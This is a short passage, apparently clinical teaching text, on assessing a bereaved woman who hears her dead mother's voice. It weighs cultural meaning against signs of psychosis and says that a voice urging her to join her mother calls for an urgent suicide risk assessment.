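The clinician makes the assessment. She needs to settle what the summary left open, and find out whether the woman hears other voices, has trouble thinking clearly or struggles to look after herself. She can also consider other causes, such as a new medicine. If the clinician knows little about the woman's faith or community, she should say so and ask.

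Only the client can say what the voice means to her and whether she wants it to stop. She may not know whether a medicine could be causing it, and she may hide part of what she hears, so her account alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

Suppose the woman says that her mother's voice wishes her goodnight, that her aunt hears it too, and that she finds it comforting. A clinician who finds no other signs of illness has no good reason to record a symptom of psychosis, and the note can describe the experience in the woman's own words. But if the voice tells her to join her mother, that command, together with her remark about being a burden to her children, calls for an urgent assessment of suicide risk, even if everyone in her family believes that the dead speak.
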